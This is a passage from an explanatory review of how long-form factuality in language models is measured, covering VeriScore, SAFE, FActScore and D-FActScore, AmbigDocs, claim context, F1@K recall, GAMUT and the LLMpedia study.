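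The checker VeriScore extracts only claims that a reliable source could confirm or contradict. Three people compared its claims with SAFE's for 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. When people checked 320 of the extracted claims against search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided. VeriScore counts undecided claims as unsupported, so a low score doesn't mean that most of the unsupported claims are false.

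Search results can lead a checker to reject true claims and accept false ones. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes how SAFE rejected a true claim that the actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in many plays, because the short extracts from Google didn't mention it. In another case, confusing extracts led SAFE to accept that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations.

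More recent work has tried to make checking cheaper. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes VeriFastScore, in which one small model extracts and checks all the claims in roughly one pass, and FaStFact, which skips some searches when the checker is already confident. When it skips a search, though, the checker relies on its own parametric knowledge, as ChatGPT did when it nearly doubled InstructGPT's score.

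*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent test of VeriScore. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims, and VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84% of them. The two researchers agreed with each other on only 78%, so some claims are hard for anyone to judge. On the claims where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

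VeriScore therefore probably underestimates precision. In this study, it measured a precision of 35% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on biographies. If the error rates from the human check apply there, the true figure is about 57% (0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35).

The results also depend on the source used for checking. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers, and the ranking changed. They were testing five training methods meant to make models more factual, but these scoring choices changed the results more than the training did.

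Larger models also do badly on prompts chosen to be difficult. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that the leading models of the time reached a precision of about 40% on *Factory*, a 2025 set of human-verified prompts.

### Two people in one biography

Even a perfect check of every claim can give the wrong result for the whole text. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked a Llama 2 model for a biography of Dick Hanley. The model wrote about one man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but the birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to a man in American football. Although the biography describes no real person, it has a FActScore of 100% because Wikipedia supports each claim for one of the two men.

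Chiang and Lee's corrected score, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks the group against that page alone. If a biography seems to describe one man but has six claims about the swimmer and four about the footballer, its score drops from 100% to 60%, but the score doesn't drop if the text clearly separates the two men.

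The researchers collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia. The table gives human judgments of 100 biographies from each of three models. The last two columns show the average number of people a reader would think the text describes and the average number it actually describes.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
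| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2, 13 billion | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama beat Tulu on FActScore but scored lower once mixing up people counted as an error. All three models had received Wikipedia passages, often about several people with the same name, so the results don't show how often models mix people up when writing closed-book. FActScore has the same flaw with or without the passages, because the flaw depends only on the finished text.

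*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) sorts answers to questions about shared names into five categories. It supplies the documents, so the test is open-book. One question is which state Judge Day was born in, and the documents describe three judges of that name. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying FActScore and D-FActScore to the paper's example answers.

| Category | Answer | FActScore | D-FActScore |
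|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Charles Bernard Day was born in Alabama, Edward William Day in Rhode Island and William Louis Day in Ohio | 100% | 100% |
| Partial | William Louis Day was born in Ohio and Charles Bernard Day in Alabama | 100% | 100% |
| Ambiguous | Judge Day was born in Ohio | 100% | 100% |
| Merged | Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island and Ohio | 100% | 33% |
| No answer | The documents do not give enough information | – | – |

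The corrected score detects merged answers but doesn't distinguish complete answers from partial or ambiguous ones. Lee and colleagues consider merged answers the worst kind because they can mislead. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 gave a complete answer to 58% of the questions, about 20 percentage points more than without them.

### Claims that lose their context

Splitting a text can also change what its claims mean. Suppose an answer states that the first *Harry Potter* film came out in London on 4 November 2001. If the extracted claim leaves out London, a checker may find the general release date of 16 November and reject the claim. *VeriFastScore* (2025) therefore follows VeriScore in requiring each claim to keep the necessary details of time and place.

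Missing context can also make a false claim look true. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Another athlete has the same name, so replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough; the claim has to specify the footballer.

Too much context causes the opposite error. If the claim also includes Jansson's date of birth and her club, the checker may reject it because the page that confirms the main fact doesn't mention those details. Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers, using evidence written to leave out an added detail. Their figures imply that the extra context made the checker wrongly reject about 2% of claims with SAFE's rewriting prompt and 10% with a simpler one. Because they designed the evidence to expose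 the problem, the rates in ordinary use may be lower.

### Readings that the answer never mentions

Precision doesn't measure whether an answer leaves out a reading of the question, because a checker looks only at the claims in the text. An answer about *Scarface* that covers only the 1983 film can have a precision of 100% if every claim in it is true, and the checker can score it without knowing that there was also a 1932 film.

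The recall in F1@K doesn't solve this, because K only sets how many true claims an answer needs. If K is 20, an answer with 20 true claims about the 1983 film gets a perfect score. An answer with 10 true claims covering both films gets a recall of 0.5 and an F1@K of 0.67, although it is the better answer to "Who directed *Scarface*?"

Choosing K therefore substitutes for knowing what a complete answer contains. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that the tested models produced for that type of prompt, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. Both standards for completeness depend on which models are tested. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models shifted F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

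A length requirement at least catches extremely short answers. After one of the training methods in the study, Llama wrote biographies with an average of only 0.4 supported claims. That version had the highest precision of all the versions (37%), but its recall was 2%.

Several newer tests have returned to using a list to measure completeness. *VeriFact* (2025) supplies reference facts for each prompt, and *Beyond Precision* (2026) also weights such facts by importance. The most detailed lists are in GAMUT, a set of 1,813 questions about photographs, mostly taken with smart glasses. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes how GAMUT's lists allow for different good answers. For example, a question about which dishes use an ingredient may require any two from a list of seven. A false statement lowers the score more than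 an omission does.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.7% on GAMUT, the highest of 14 models. The score depends on recognising what is in the photograph as well as on knowledge. GAMUT's lists, like ASQA's, can be incomplete.

### An encyclopedia written from memory

In *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), the largest closed-book test of this kind, the subjects came from the model's own articles rather than from a fixed set of questions. The model first wrote an encyclopedia article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, with links to other subjects. A program filtered the links, the model wrote articles about the remaining subjects, and the process repeated. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini produced about a million articles this way. Shorter runs by DeepSeek and Llama models and some runs on single topics brought the total to about 1.3 million.

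The researchers checked a sample of the articles. GPT-4.1-nano extracted up to ten claims from each one and compared them with a source found by searching only for the subject's name, so that the article's wording couldn't influence the search. It labelled each claim supported, refuted or, if the source didn't settle it, insufficient.

Of 1,000 random articles written by GPT-5-mini, 567 had a subject with a Wikipedia page. In those articles, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled. The model scores 68.4% if unsettled claims count against it, as in FActScore, but 97.1% if they are left out, as in Saeed and Razniewski's definition of precision.

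Saeed and Razniewski (2026) conclude in *LLMPEDIA*, a companion paper about the project's website, that a model's main failure in long texts is "silence, not error". This is easy to misread, because "silence" refers to missing evidence in the sources. GPT-5-mini did make these claims, but Wikipedia neither confirmed nor contradicted them, so the share of false claims could be anywhere from 1.2% to about 32%.

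Some of the unsettled claims are true. Wikipedia did not settle six of the ten claims in an article about the annual meeting of a linguistics association, but other reliable websites supported five of those six. Still, a low refutation rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because encyclopedias rarely list what did not happen. PerplexityAI, for instance, generated the claim that the actor Julia Faye had a role in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. The role appears on neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's. Min and colleagues counted the claim as an error, but under LLMpedia's labels it would probably be "insufficient".

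The unsettled share also grew as subjects became more obscure, from 4% for articles one link away from Vannevar Bush to 43% for those six links away, while the refuted share never exceeded 2%. Saeed and Razniewski take this to mean that the model contains facts the sources don't cover. That may be part of the explanation, but models make more mistakes about obscure subjects on tests with known answers, so many of the unsettled claims could be made up.

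Thinking helps models recall single facts, but in a trial on 500 articles, raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort from minimal to low reduced the share of supported claims from 89.5% to 84.6%. Saeed and Razniewski suggest that longer reasoning added speculative details.

The check covers only what the articles contain, so an omitted fact may still be in the model's parameters. Ambiguous names can also leave whole subjects without articles. If the model links to the German city of Dresden and then to an American town, writing both as "Dresden", the program treats the second link as a repeat. The town gets no article, and the encyclopedia's accuracy score doesn't reflect the omission.
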